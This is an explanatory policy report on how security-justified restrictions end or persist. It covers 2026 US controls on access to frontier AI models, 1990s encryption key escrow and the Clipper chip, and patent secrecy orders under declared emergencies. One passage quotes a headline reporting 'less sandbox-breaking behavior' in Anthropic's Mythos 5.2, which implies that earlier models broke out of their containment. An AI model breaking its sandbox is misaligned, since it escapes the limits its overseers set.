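# How Security-Justified Restrictions on Access to Dangerous Technologies End or Become Permanent

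## What a security-justified access arrangement is and the ways it can end

Governments and companies sometimes limit who may use a technology, or demand special access to it, because they fear what an enemy or a criminal could do with it. They often call these arrangements temporary. Some end within weeks or years, while others stay in force long after the original fear has passed, and the first announcement is usually a poor predictor of which will happen.

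In the summer of 2026, the US government lifted one set of access restrictions but kept a wider system in place. It placed export controls on two Anthropic AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 12 and lifted them on June 30, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The wider system came from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed on June 2. The order lets AI developers show their strongest models to the government first and work with it to choose the first outside users. Officials finished the framework for this by the beginning of August and were using it in September without having published it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on October 13, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*.

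The restriction has ended for people who wanted to use Fable 5, but the government still has a hand in who gets the newest models first. Critics and the White House disagree about how to describe what remains. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the critics' case in its title. A White House official rejected that reading, telling the news site Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models (*Scoop*, 2026).

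### The two directions of access

An access arrangement is a rule or agreement that sets who may use a technology, or who may see what passes through it, and on what terms. It is security-justified when the people who impose it defend it by citing a threat rather than price, copyright or the customer's age. The definition covers agreements as well as commands, so the American system belongs in the comparison even though people dispute whether it is voluntary. It also covers arrangements that companies impose on their own.

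One such arrangement is a restricted tier, in which only vetted users may have one version of a technology and the public gets a weaker or more guarded one. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026 only to organisations that had passed its Cyber Verification Program, according to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026). The public got Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with different safeguards. A restricted tier can also allow partial access. Anthropic's enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 inside a code-scanning product without passing the verification programme, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

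Other arrangements give authorities access to the information a technology protects. Key escrow is the classic example. People can still use encryption, but someone deposits a copy of each key so that the authorities can obtain it and read the messages.

One measure can both give the authorities access to a technology and restrict access for others. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns "covered frontier models", which are AI models whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold set by the National Security Agency. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it. The developer can also work with the government to choose those trusted partners, which are organisations that use a frontier model before the general public or instead of it.

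It is easier to tell whether an arrangement has ended when it restricts users than when it gives officials access. Users notice when a restriction ends because they can get the technology, but officials' access can end or continue without any outsider learning of it. CBS News noted that the American framework doesn't require the administration or the companies to publish the results of a review, or even to say whether a company took part.

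### Four outcomes

It helps to keep the measure (the law, order or company policy) apart from its function, which is whatever it does to the people it shuts out or lets in. The four outcomes then look like this:

| Outcome | The measure | The function | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse | Ends on its expiry date | Stops | Nobody |
| Deliberate repeal | Ends because someone withdraws it | Stops | Whoever holds the power to withdraw it |
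| Renewal | Continues past its expiry date | Continues | Whoever holds the power to renew it |
| Replacement | Ends in name | Continues under another measure | Whoever ends the old measure and whoever adopts the new one |

The June 2026 export controls ended by repeal rather than expiry. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote a letter saying that exporting the two models no longer required a licence, as Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* reported from Reuters material. Easing an arrangement does not count as ending it. Four days before the letter, the government had let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, which changed the arrangement's terms but left it in place.

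A measure with no expiry date can also continue by default. This kind of persistence is the easiest to overlook because it leaves no renewals or votes to find.

Replacement is the hardest kind of ending to count. The end of the old measure is dated and documented, often with a press release. Its successor may come from a different agency, under a different name, months later, or may already have been in force when the old one ended. Anyone who checks which laws on a list are still in force will therefore record each replacement as an ending. Replacement can also happen across the two directions of access. When the June controls ended and foreign users regained access, Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on releases of "Mythos, Fable, and future models", and Anthropic promised designated officials expanded early access to models that push the frontier in areas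 relevant to national security. "Replacement" is probably too strong a word for this, since the exclusion of foreign nationals did end. But recording only "ended after 18 days" would omit the expanded access promised to officials.

A workable test of whether a new measure replaces an old one is to check whether a person the old measure shut out is still shut out, and whether an official who could look inside still can. If both are true and the new measure addresses the same threat, it is a replacement, whatever its title.

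Repeal can still be hard to distinguish from slow replacement. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe AI, in October 2023. Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, and signed Executive Order 14409 more than sixteen months later. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some tasks in the newer order resemble tasks in the old one, and the Center for American Progress considers the newer programme much larger. Repeal followed by a new measure seems the better label, because the gap was long and the trigger was new. Anthropic had announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had unusual hacking abilities. But Anthropic also described nearly two years of earlier work with the government on testing models before release, so at least one function continued between the two orders.

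It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and describe the function too loosely. If the function were "government interest in dangerous technology", no arrangement would ever count as having ended, and every repeal would count as a change in name only. The description has to name the technology, the people shut out or let in, and the person who decides.

Restricted releases of AI models can form a recurring arrangement, in which a developer lifts the restriction on one model and imposes a similar one on the next. A restricted tier then always exists, although each restriction is short. In late June 2026, at the government's request, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners and announced a public launch for July 9. OpenAI wrote at the time that it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. In September its chief executive,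 Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its next powerful model for government review and called the process productive. A review does not itself restrict access, and one more submission does not prove a pattern. Still, checking each month whether the government sees the newest models first could reveal a continuous arrangement that a model-by-model count would record as a series of quick endings.

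### What happens if nobody acts

A measure's default is whether it ends or continues if nobody acts. Ordinary laws continue by default, since they stay in force until a legislature repeals them. If a restriction ends by default, its supporters must find time on a crowded agenda, assemble a majority and make their case in public to keep it. If it continues by default, its opponents must do all of this to end it, and they must also accept the blame if something terrible happens soon afterward.

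Drafters have four main ways to handle the end of a measure. The pandemic laws of 2020 include examples of all four, though they are not access arrangements.

A sunset clause ends a measure on a set date unless someone acts to renew it. How strictly it limits the measure's duration depends on the renewal rule. Most of Scotland's first coronavirus act was to expire after six months, and the Scottish Parliament could extend it twice, by six months each time, for a maximum of 18 months. The UK-wide Coronavirus Act had a two-year limit, but ministers could, with Parliament's agreement, extend it by six months at a time, any number of times.

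A review duty requires someone to examine a measure and report on it, but the measure continues by default. The UK act required a minister to publish a report every two months and state that the status of the act's provisions was appropriate, but it set no criteria for judging this. A minister could meet that duty indefinitely without any provision ending. The act also gave the House of Commons a vote every six months on whether the temporary provisions should "not yet expire". This was a stronger check than the report, because a vote against keeping them would have started the process of ending them.

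An end condition tied to facts keeps a measure in force only while some state of affairs lasts. In Germany, certain federal powers against infectious disease were available only if the Bundestag, the federal parliament, had proclaimed a pandemic emergency. Such a condition has some effect if outsiders can measure the fact, but it is close to having no end provision if the body that holds the power also declares the emergency. A restriction on an AI model might last only until public models can do the same things. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued along these lines against the June controls, claiming that the capability at issue was already widely available from other companies' models.

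Finally, an arrangement may have no end provision, as with Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service lists nine tasks under the order. Eight are due by August 1, 2026, and the ninth, prosecuting AI-assisted cybercrime, is ongoing. All the dates are for starting something. The 30 days of government access limit the government's head start on each model, not how long the system lasts. The order also has no rule for when a model stops being "covered", although the agency could in principle move the threshold.

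A measure with no end provision stays in force until someone decides to end it, so it is not necessarily permanent. A president can revoke an executive order in an afternoon, and Executive Order 14110 lasted less than fifteen months.

### What counts as evidence of permanence

An observer can tell that a measure has not ended so far, but not that it is permanent. Three signs suggest that it may not end soon.

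The simplest indicator is how many years a restriction has been in force, especially since the original threat faded. It works for old restrictions but is nearly useless for the AI arrangements of 2026, which have existed for only months. It is also less reliable where the threat has not faded. A pathogen may be as dangerous after thirty years of control as it was at the start, and a careful legislature might choose the same control again.

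Renewal without change is more informative, but it can mean either that the people renewing the measure examined it and found it sound, or that they did not examine it closely. Debates, amendments and the size of the vote can help show which. A long series of unchanged renewals suggests that the expiry date has become a formality, though a single one shows little.

Another sign is growth in scope, when the measure comes to cover more technologies, people or purposes than its makers first gave as the reason for it. This can appear early, so it is the most useful sign for young arrangements. It also bears most directly on the ratchet hypothesis, the idea that emergency powers shrink after an emergency but never back to their earlier level. Growth in the number of organisations with access is different, because it loosens the restriction. The Tech Portal reported an example in June 2026, when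 Anthropic extended access to its Mythos models to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Restricting more models would widen the scope. Both changes can happen in the same year, and a company or government will prefer to announce the loosening.

### How the cases were chosen

This report compares seven cases or groups of cases: key escrow for encryption in the 1990s; patent secrecy and export controls that rested on declared emergencies; surveillance and counterterrorism laws; the deliberate degrading of the civilian GPS signal; controls on dangerous chemicals and pathogens; restricted releases that AI developers run themselves; and the US government's role in access to frontier models in 2026. They were chosen mainly because they include both measures that ended and measures that did not, since a set made up only of well-known measures that survived would have wrongly suggested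 that temporary restrictions never end.

The cases were chosen partly by their outcome, so the share that ended can't be used to estimate how likely a new restriction is to end. The cases are also mostly American, and they are not independent, since export controls appear in more than one. Well-documented restrictions are overrepresented too. A restriction that lapsed quietly, without a lawsuit or industry opposition, leaves few public records, and a secret one that continues may leave none.

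Seven cases can still support some conclusions. One clear counterexample refutes a claim that such measures always end, or that they never do. When two otherwise similar measures had different end provisions and different outcomes, comparing them makes it more plausible that the provisions mattered, but does not prove it. The two AI cases support fewer conclusions than the others because, as of December 2026, they have undergone some early changes but have not reached an outcome.

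## Key escrow for encryption, 1993 to 2000

For most of the 1990s, the US government tried to let the public have strong encryption while keeping its own ability to read what people encrypted. Its method was key escrow, which went through several versions, but few companies or customers used any of them. The government applied pressure mainly through export controls on encryption, which were older than the escrow policy and partly outlived it.

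### Why officials feared strong encryption

Encryption scrambles a message using a secret number called a key, and only someone with the right key can unscramble it. Each bit added to a key's length doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 56-bit key, as in the widely used Data Encryption Standard (DES), has about 72 quadrillion possible values, 65,536 times as many as a 40-bit key.

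The National Security Agency (NSA) listens to foreign communications, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) taps telephones with court approval. Encryption that neither could break threatened both kinds of work. In a classified 1992 report, quoted in Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, the FBI warned of "an electronic sanctuary for conducting criminal activities". It wanted a ban on any cryptography that police could not decrypt in real time.

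Americans could legally use any encryption they liked at home, but companies needed a State Department licence to export it because the government classed it as a munition. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history of the dispute by three critics of escrow, reports that officials refused most applications for products with keys longer than 40 bits. Many companies could not afford to make two versions of a product, so they sold the weaker one to Americans too. The export rules therefore limited what Americans could buy, although Congress had never voted for a domestic limit.

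Clinton Brooks, an assistant deputy director of the NSA, expected encryption to spread anyway. From 1989 he worked on key escrow as a compromise, modelled on the search warrant. People could have encryption as strong as they liked, but the keys would be deposited, and officials would need legal authority to get them. According to *Clipper Chip* (Levy 2001), Brooks wanted a national debate first, because the system would need public trust and an elaborate infrastructure. Some of his colleagues thought it was heresy to build a back door and then tell people about it.

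AT&T upset this plan in 1992 by preparing to sell a telephone scrambler that used DES. On October 13, the FBI's director, William Sessions, phoned AT&T's chief executive and asked him to use an escrow chip instead. AT&T agreed, provided the government made key escrow its standard, and the government promised to buy thousands of the devices. The NSA already had an escrow chip, Capstone, but it was too demanding for the phone, so engineers made a simpler version called Clipper.

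### How the Clipper chip was to work

The White House announced Clipper on April 16, 1993. Its cipher, Skipjack, used 80-bit keys, and the NSA kept the design secret. For that reason Skipjack came only inside tamper-resistant chips, which a single contractor made. A panel of outside experts examined the cipher and estimated that 36 years would pass before breaking it cost as little as breaking DES did in 1993. (Skipjack's keys have 24 more bits, so this is what you get if the cost of computing halves every eighteen months.)

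Each chip had a serial number and a permanent key of its own, the unit key. The government would split a copy of the unit key into two parts and give one to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the other to the Treasury Department. Neither part alone was any help in finding the whole key. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, explains how police were to open an intercepted call:

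1. The two phones agree on a new key for that call, the session key, and encrypt the conversation with it.
2. Each chip also sends a Law Enforcement Access Field of 128 bits. This holds the chip's serial number (32 bits), the session key encrypted under the unit key (80 bits) and a checksum (16 bits), which lets the other chip check that the field is valid. A "family key" shared by all the chips encrypts the whole field. The receiving chip will not decrypt the call until it has accepted a valid field.
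3. The police record the call and the field. They open the field with the family key and read the serial number.
4. They take the serial number and their legal authorisation to the two agencies, and each agency releases its part of the unit key.
5. They combine the parts, use the unit key to decrypt the session key, and use the session key to decrypt the conversation.

The unit key never changed, so anyone who obtained it for one call could decrypt every other recorded call from the same chip, with only legal procedure to prevent it.

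Officials split the keys to reassure people who feared illegal wiretaps. This did not address Senator Patrick Leahy's objection, at a 1994 hearing, that a sophisticated criminal would hardly choose the one code to which the government held the keys. Officials were counting on the market to solve that problem. Clipper was voluntary, but the government planned to buy so many devices that other buyers and manufacturers would follow.

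### From a chip to an export bargain

NIST asked for public comments on the Clipper chip in 1993 and received 320, two of them favourable, according to Kehl and colleagues. In February 1994 it adopted the technology anyway as a voluntary federal standard, the Escrowed Encryption Standard. In a CNN/Time poll the next month, 80 percent of Americans opposed the chip.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, tested a newer escrow device that the NSA had given him and found that the checksum on the access field was too short. A computer could try counterfeit fields until the chip at the other end accepted one. The user would then have the full protection of Skipjack, while the police would record a field that could not help them decrypt the conversation. The government therefore could not rely on the access it had designed the system to provide, although the flaw did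 not expose anyone's conversations. The New York Times put the story at the top of its front page.

Private demand was weak as well. AT&T was the only company that made a full product with the chip, and it charged more than $1,000 for each device. It had also withdrawn the DES version, so customers could no longer buy the phone without escrow. The device encrypted a call only if the person at the other end had one too, so it was a poor purchase unless many other people bought one. The government's own order supported sales but could not solve that problem.

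Officials continued to pursue key escrow after giving up on the chip. In 1995 they proposed that companies build escrow into software, with keys of up to 64 bits, and that government-certified private agents hold copies of the keys. In July 1996 they proposed a worldwide system in which "trusted private sector parties" would hold spare keys. By then they called it "key recovery" and advertised it as a service for people who lost their keys. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the Clinton administration's committee on encryption, told Jarvis and Martin that the remaining issue was "who holds the keys".

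These replacements served the same function as Clipper. The Commerce Department's 1996 export rules defined recovery products as ones that let officials obtain the plaintext with legal authority but without the user's cooperation or knowledge, which Clipper was also meant to do. Congress did not make any version compulsory, and CALEA, the wiretap-capability law it passed in 1994, did not require phone companies to decrypt what customers had encrypted for themselves.

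In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published a study of more than 700 pages that Congress had requested. The council recommended that no law should bar any form of encryption within the United States and that policy should follow the market more closely. It also recommended that export controls be "progressively relaxed but not eliminated". The study still helped critics of escrow a lot, because it came from neither the software industry nor the privacy groups.

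### The offer that was to expire in 1998

On October 1, 1996, Vice President Al Gore offered companies a trade. They could export 56-bit encryption without escrow for two years if they committed themselves to key recovery. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) gave the conditions:

- The bureau, which was part of the Commerce Department, would review each product once before export.
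- The manufacturer had to submit a business and marketing plan with detailed steps towards making or selling recoverable products.
- Permission lasted six months at a time, and renewal depended on whether the company had met the benchmarks in its plan.
- The whole offer would end on December 31, 1998.

The six-month permits were added late. Gore had asked for tighter terms to limit the harm to law enforcement, and John Deutch, then director of the Central Intelligence Agency, suggested the permits as a "tougher approach" in *Modifications to Encryption Proposal* (1996).

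Unlike most sunset clauses, this one would have ended a relaxation rather than a restriction. If nobody acted, companies would again need escrow to export anything stronger than 40 bits. That default gave officials leverage over any company that took the 56-bit permission and then did nothing about key recovery.

Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and Hewlett-Packard, formed an alliance to develop key recovery, and it grew to more than fifty members. It is unclear how many of them sincerely supported key recovery. Jim Bidzos, who ran the encryption company RSA Data Security and belonged to the alliance, attacked key recovery in the New York Times in 1997. He later recalled that some members had wanted to help, while others just hadn't wanted to say no to the government.

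In the same months, the government moved civilian encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's export list. The White House's *Encryption Export Policy* (1996) justified the move by citing the growing civilian use of encryption and the value of the market. The Bureau of Export Administration wrote that the transfer "maintains a continuity of controls". John Gilmore (2025), in *NSA's Clint Brooks retrospective on key escrow*, also sees continuity, calling this sort of transfer a way to continue rules that he and other opponents had beaten in court.

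President Clinton's directive set no end date for the controls, which rested on a declared emergency because the general export-control statute had expired. In an accompanying order, he exempted encryption from the export-law procedures for considering whether foreigners could buy comparable goods elsewhere. He said the government could not discuss the facts in public or in court without revealing secrets. As a result, however much evidence critics collected about foreign products, it could not legally oblige the government to lift the controls.

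Gore announced new terms on September 16, 1998, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) put them into effect on December 31, the day the two-year offer was due to end. The new rule made the temporary relaxation a lasting one and abolished the key-recovery plans and six-month reviews that had been required for it. Companies could now export 56-bit products to all but seven countries after one technical review. They could also sell encryption of any strength to certain foreign customers, including insurers, health organisations and online merchants in listed countries.

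A return to 40 bits would have been awkward by then. Even the 1996 rule let companies keep servicing the customers they had won during the two years and sell them limited extra quantities. 56-bit encryption also no longer looked strong. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, used a purpose-built machine to find a DES key in less than three days. Any serious government could afford to do the same. Companies got 56-bit exports without conditions just as customers had reason to want something better, which may be why some executives told reporters that the change fell far short of what they needed. *U.S. to Loosen Encryption Restrictions* (Los Angeles Times, 1998) reports both their relief and their complaints.

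### The liberalisation of 2000 and what outlasted it

The strongest argument against the remaining controls was that foreigners could get encryption elsewhere. In 1993, an American software trade association counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. In June 1999, researchers at George Washington University reported that more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries made or distributed such products, and judged their average quality comparable to that of American products. These counts are good evidence that the controls no longer kept strong encryption from foreigners, but poor evidence of how much American companies lost. One institute projected losses of $35 billion to $95 billion over five years, a range so wide that the estimate probably involved a good deal of guesswork.

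On September 16, 1999, the White House announced that it would lift nearly all the restrictions on retail encryption products. The new rules, issued in January 2000, allowed companies to export encryption of any strength to individuals, businesses and other non-government customers, and allowed programmers to publish encryption source code online without applying for a licence. By this time 258 members of the House of Representatives, a majority, had sponsored a bill to relax the controls by law, so the administration may have chosen to act before Congress did.

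Several parts of the old system stayed. Sales to foreign governments and sanctioned countries remained restricted. A further rule that October still required companies to submit finished products for review (Federal Register, 2000). A company that sent test versions abroad had to report the names and addresses of its testers, except individual consumers, every six months. Years later BIS, the successor to the Bureau of Export Administration, dropped some of the notification duties and kept others. It also abolished the special export permission for key-recovery products, which had remained after the key-recovery policy ended.

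NIST did not withdraw the Escrowed Encryption Standard until 2015. The standard had no expiry date, and because it was voluntary, nobody had much reason to remove it for two decades.

Old software written to satisfy the export rules did more damage than old paperwork. In March 2015, researchers discovered that attackers could make vulnerable browsers fall back on the short keys that companies had built into their products in the 1990s. An attacker could crack such a key within hours and steal passwords. Kehl and colleagues report that the bug affected connections to hundreds of thousands of websites or more, and that researchers found a similar one two months later. The legal reason for the weak keys had disappeared fifteen years earlier, but engineers had never removed all the code.

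### Why the policy failed

Key escrow had lost most of its political support by late 1997, and the government dropped the last key-recovery conditions at the end of 1998. The export controls on strong encryption lasted until January 2000. An event in 1999 can therefore help explain the end of the export controls but not the end of escrow.

Export controls and escrow also differed in what happened if nobody acted. The controls stayed in force, and Congress passed none of the encryption bills before it, whether for or against escrow. Escrow depended on companies to design and sell products and to arrange for someone to hold the keys, so it failed if they did nothing. William Reinsch, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department, said everybody understood that "it wouldn't work if the companies didn't want to make it work".

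Jarvis and Martin, in a study from Royal Holloway, University of London, think the companies' commercial argument was decisive. Microsoft and others told the administration that foreigners would not buy products if the US government held the keys. In 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse escrow, and the European Commission rejected it. That ended hopes of an international system in which every country's companies would face the same disadvantage. McConnell called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". He added that the officials dealing with encryption were more receptive to industry's arguments than to those about privacy.

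The study is based on interviews with 11 of the 55 people the researchers asked, held more than twenty years after the events. The researchers acknowledge that some participants may have been protecting their reputations. But McConnell, Reinsch and the NSA's former general counsel Stewart Baker had all worked for the government and had no obvious motive to exaggerate industry's part. The one clear dissenter was Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, who did not see industry as a big influence and credited court rulings and public anger about privacy.

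The commercial argument may have won without being correct. Baker said "nobody looked too closely" at it. He thought companies might have sold escrowed products in, for example, Turkey, with the keys held there and subject to Turkish courts. But nobody in the government could credibly tell software companies what their customers would buy.

Technical weakness explains the end of the chip better than the end of the escrow policy. Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's discovery the "final death blow" to Clipper, but for more than three years afterward the government kept promoting escrow in forms that did not use the chip. Blaze thinks escrow would probably have failed even if the mechanism had been sound. A growing database of everyone's keys would have attracted thieves, and Clipper required special hardware for something that software was starting to do almost for free. The second objection is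 as much commercial as technical, so the technical and commercial explanations overlap.

In 1997 a group of leading cryptographers extended the technical case to key recovery in general. They wrote that a system on the scale the government wanted was "far beyond the experience and current competency of the field". Jim Dempsey, who worked for the privacy group that convened them, said their work stopped officials from simply asking for trust. Jarvis and Martin think the technical arguments had at most a minor effect, because officials might have accepted some extra risk in return for access. That seems a little too dismissive, since the cryptographers also predicted much higher costs for users, and companies would have had to sell the resulting systems.

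Opposition on civil-liberties grounds was strong from the start. One petition against Clipper gathered more than 50,000 signatures, a large number for the internet of the time. Activists also went to court. In a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, a federal judge in California ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and she later held that the Commerce Department's export rules were unconstitutional. McConnell said that the policy papers he sent to senior officials never mentioned these cases as relevant to escrow. The cases may have had more effect on the export controls. Gilmore says the government gave in on exports after it lost its appeal against Bernstein. This fits the order of events, although pressure from Congress and industry was also growing.

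Baker doubted that privacy groups could have won alone, since he considered them formidable with Silicon Valley's support but much less so without it. He also said that technology companies had long supported such groups for business reasons. If he is right, it makes little sense to divide the credit between them, because the companies brought money and access while the activists gave the cause a principle the public could support.

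The remaining explanation is that the policy was rushed. David Kalat of the consultancy BRG (2019) writes that it had to follow "an artificial timetable created by AT&T's production schedule". Participants' accounts support him on the facts. Baker told Levy that without the AT&T phone the new administration could have taken its time and decided in 1994. Brooks later wrote that he had hoped to use the internet for "a national deliberation", and blamed opponents for spreading misinformation. Gilmore, who quotes this, replies that the deliberation did take place and that the NSA had no good answers to questions such as why every other government would not demand the keys as well.

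The policy probably lost its best chance of a friendly reception because it was rushed. Kalat's further claim that rushed engineering caused the flaw in the chip is doubtful, because Blaze found the flaw in a device built on Capstone, the fuller design that Brooks's team had been working on before AT&T's phone came along. The government had over four years after 1993 to revise its proposal and consult industry and foreign governments, but it still could not find a version that enough of them would accept.

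The order in which the government relaxed its export rules supports the view that the outcome was more a victory for the market than for privacy. The government relaxed the rules early for banks, and in December 1998 for insurers, health organisations, online merchants and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. The permission for online merchants covered buying and selling, but the Bureau of Export Administration specifically excluded "general purpose messaging". In August 1999 the administration's own advisers complained that it had neglected individuals. Individuals abroad got free access to strong American encryption only in 2000, after most of the commercially important customers had it.

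Encryption did not defeat police wiretaps as quickly as police had feared. Blaze cites official figures for 2010, when investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps and it never prevented them from getting the evidence. In 2021, Baker insisted that the NSA's warnings had been right and that the harm from unbreakable encryption was only beginning to show.

The NSA found other ways to get access to encrypted communications. Documents that its former contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 describe a programme called BULLRUN, which aimed among other things to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems". This resembles escrow, but without a public announcement, a court order or a key split between two agencies. Jarvis and Martin think it possible that the NSA invested more in covert access because it had lost the public argument. The evidence is mostly timing.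 A British intelligence document from 2010 dates the NSA's "aggressive, multi-pronged effort" to the previous decade, so it would have begun at about the time the export controls fell.

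## Patent secrecy and export controls that rested on declared emergencies

The encryption export rules of the 1990s rested on a declared national emergency, as several other American controls have. Such a control lasts as long as the declaration behind it, so it can outlast the original threat. A patent law from the Korean War rested on an emergency declaration for 27 years. The general export-control system relied on one for about 23 of the 24 years after 1994, because Congress had let the underlying statute expire.

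### What a secrecy order does to an inventor

An inventor who wants a patent must describe the invention in enough detail for a skilled person to make it. In 1917 Congress let the Commissioner of Patents keep dangerous inventions secret, but only while the country was at war. It removed the wartime condition in 1940. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which President Truman signed in February 1952, made the power permanent. Its supporters argued that inventions useful in war are developed in peacetime. They also wanted to act quickly because the coming peace treaty with Japan would have ended the temporary laws and the secrecy of applications held under them.

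Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the Commissioner must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent if the head of a defence agency believes that publication would harm national security. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*, the mildest orders forbid only export and allow disclosure for legitimate business, while the strictest require the inventor to store the application securely and tell nobody. An inventor who deliberately breaks an order risks two years in prison, a $10,000 fine and the loss of the patent.

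David Pelton Moore, an inventor and patent attorney, applied for a patent on a rubber-based explosive in 1955. He had interested the United Mine Workers in paying for production. In March 1956 he received a secrecy order and never learned which agency had asked for it. The order lasted just over a year, but Moore testified that it ended the union's interest because he could no longer explain the invention to anyone new.

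Moore's case appears in the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the most thorough public investigation of the system. The law entitles inventors to seek compensation, but the committee called this right "more illusory than real". The Defense Department had received 29 claims since 1945, while the military's patent board had requested more than 41,000 secrecy orders since 1940. Two inventors who sued over an Air Force order settled for $63,000 in 2015.

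An inventor can also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, but arguing against an order is hard without knowing the reason for it. The government keeps its list of sensitive subjects secret. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) notes that the last readable version, from 1971, included inflatable boats. Nestor argues that the orders may violate the constitutional protection of free speech, but courts have hardly examined the question. Most orders cover inventions by the government or its contractors, who usually expect secrecy and have little reason to sue. Private inventors received about 15 new orders a year between 2020 and 2024.

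### The emergency that lasted from 1950 to 1978

Outside of war or a declared emergency, a secrecy order lasts one year. The Commissioner can renew it for another year only if the agency that requested it decides that the national interest still requires secrecy. An order in force during a war lasts until a year after the fighting ends, and one in force during a declared emergency lasts until six months after the emergency ends.

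Truman had declared an emergency in December 1950, after China entered the Korean War, so the one-year limit had no practical effect when the act became law. A military patent lawyer had asked about this at the 1951 hearings and was told the existing emergency would count.

The fighting in Korea stopped in 1953, but no president ended the emergency. The number of secrecy orders rose from 3,435 in the summer of 1951 to 6,149 at the end of 1958, and then stayed between about 4,100 and 5,100 for two decades. Agencies could withdraw an order at any time, but they had no duty to review it. In one case, the Air Force declassified some radar-absorbing tiles in September 1970, partly because the technology had advanced, but the secrecy order on their patent application stayed in force until February 1975.

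Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, which ended the Truman emergency on September 14, 1978, after a two-year period for the government to prepare. The old secrecy orders stayed in force for six more months. Agencies had until March 14, 1979, to decide whether to keep each one, and they renewed 3,300. There had been 4,109 orders at the start of 1978, so perhaps a fifth ended. The exact share is unknown because the two counts are from different dates and the Patent Office was also issuing new orders.

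The NSA went much further. It began its review before the deadline, withdrew 62 orders in a single year and was down to seven by 1980. It had probably been keeping many orders that it no longer needed. The deadline may not have been the only reason for the withdrawals, though. In April 1978 the NSA had obtained a secrecy order against George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had invented an encryption device. Newspapers across the country covered the story, and the government withdrew the order within two months.

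### Yearly renewal since 1979

The end of the emergency restored the one-year limit, but the number of orders still grew. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives the Patent Office's figures:

| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders rescinded | In force at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 |
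| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 |

*National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), an anonymous web page evidently updated since its printed date, lists 102 new orders, 30 rescissions and 6,543 orders in force for 2025. These numbers are consistent with the official total for 2024, but they are less reliable than the figures in the table.

In 2023 the total passed the 1958 figure, even though agencies now had to renew every order each year. The total grew because agencies gave up so few old orders, not because they were imposing more new ones than before. The Patent Office issued 243 orders in fiscal 1979, more than in any year from 2020 to 2023. From 2021 to 2024, each year's total equals the previous year's total plus new orders minus rescissions. So unless the office counts expired orders as rescinded, no order ended in those years simply because nobody renewed it.

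Secrecy orders may persist partly because agencies don't treat renewal as a fresh decision. In 1980 the military's patent board wrote in a draft letter that its practice was to keep an order in effect "while any portion of the application is classified". Whoever renews an order therefore only has to check whether any of the application is still classified. The board also required the Army, Navy and Air Force to agree before it lifted an order, although any one of them could ask for a new order.

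Another possibility is that most of these inventions do need decades of secrecy, since many are weapons technology. The Federation of American Scientists reported that Gerald Ross applied in 1977 for a patent on a way to defeat radio jamming and received it in 2014. Jamming was still a military problem in 2014, so the delay doesn't show that anyone was careless. Outsiders can't judge whether the other orders need to last as long, because they can't read the applications.

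### How a declared emergency ends

The National Emergencies Act was meant to prevent another emergency like Truman's. When it passed, four old emergencies were still in force, including one that President Roosevelt had declared during the banking crisis of 1933. For new emergencies, the act set up this procedure:

1. The president declares the emergency, informs Congress and names the statutes that give the powers the administration intends to use.
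2. The emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president renews it. To do that, the president publishes a notice in the Federal Register and sends it to Congress during the 90 days before the anniversary.
3. Every six months, each house of Congress must meet to consider a vote on whether to end the emergency.
4. The president can end it at any time by proclamation, and Congress can end it by passing a resolution.

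The requirement that presidents name the statutes they are using in an emergency probably explains why secrecy orders did not become open-ended again. The patent law still extended orders during "a national emergency declared by the President", and President Carter declared a new one in November 1979, after Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage. But he did not name the patent law among the powers he was using. The House committee described 1980 as the first full year in which neither war nor an emergency had prolonged the orders.

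The yearly expiry date works like a sunset clause, but it is a weaker limit than it appears because the president who declared the emergency can also renew it with a short notice.

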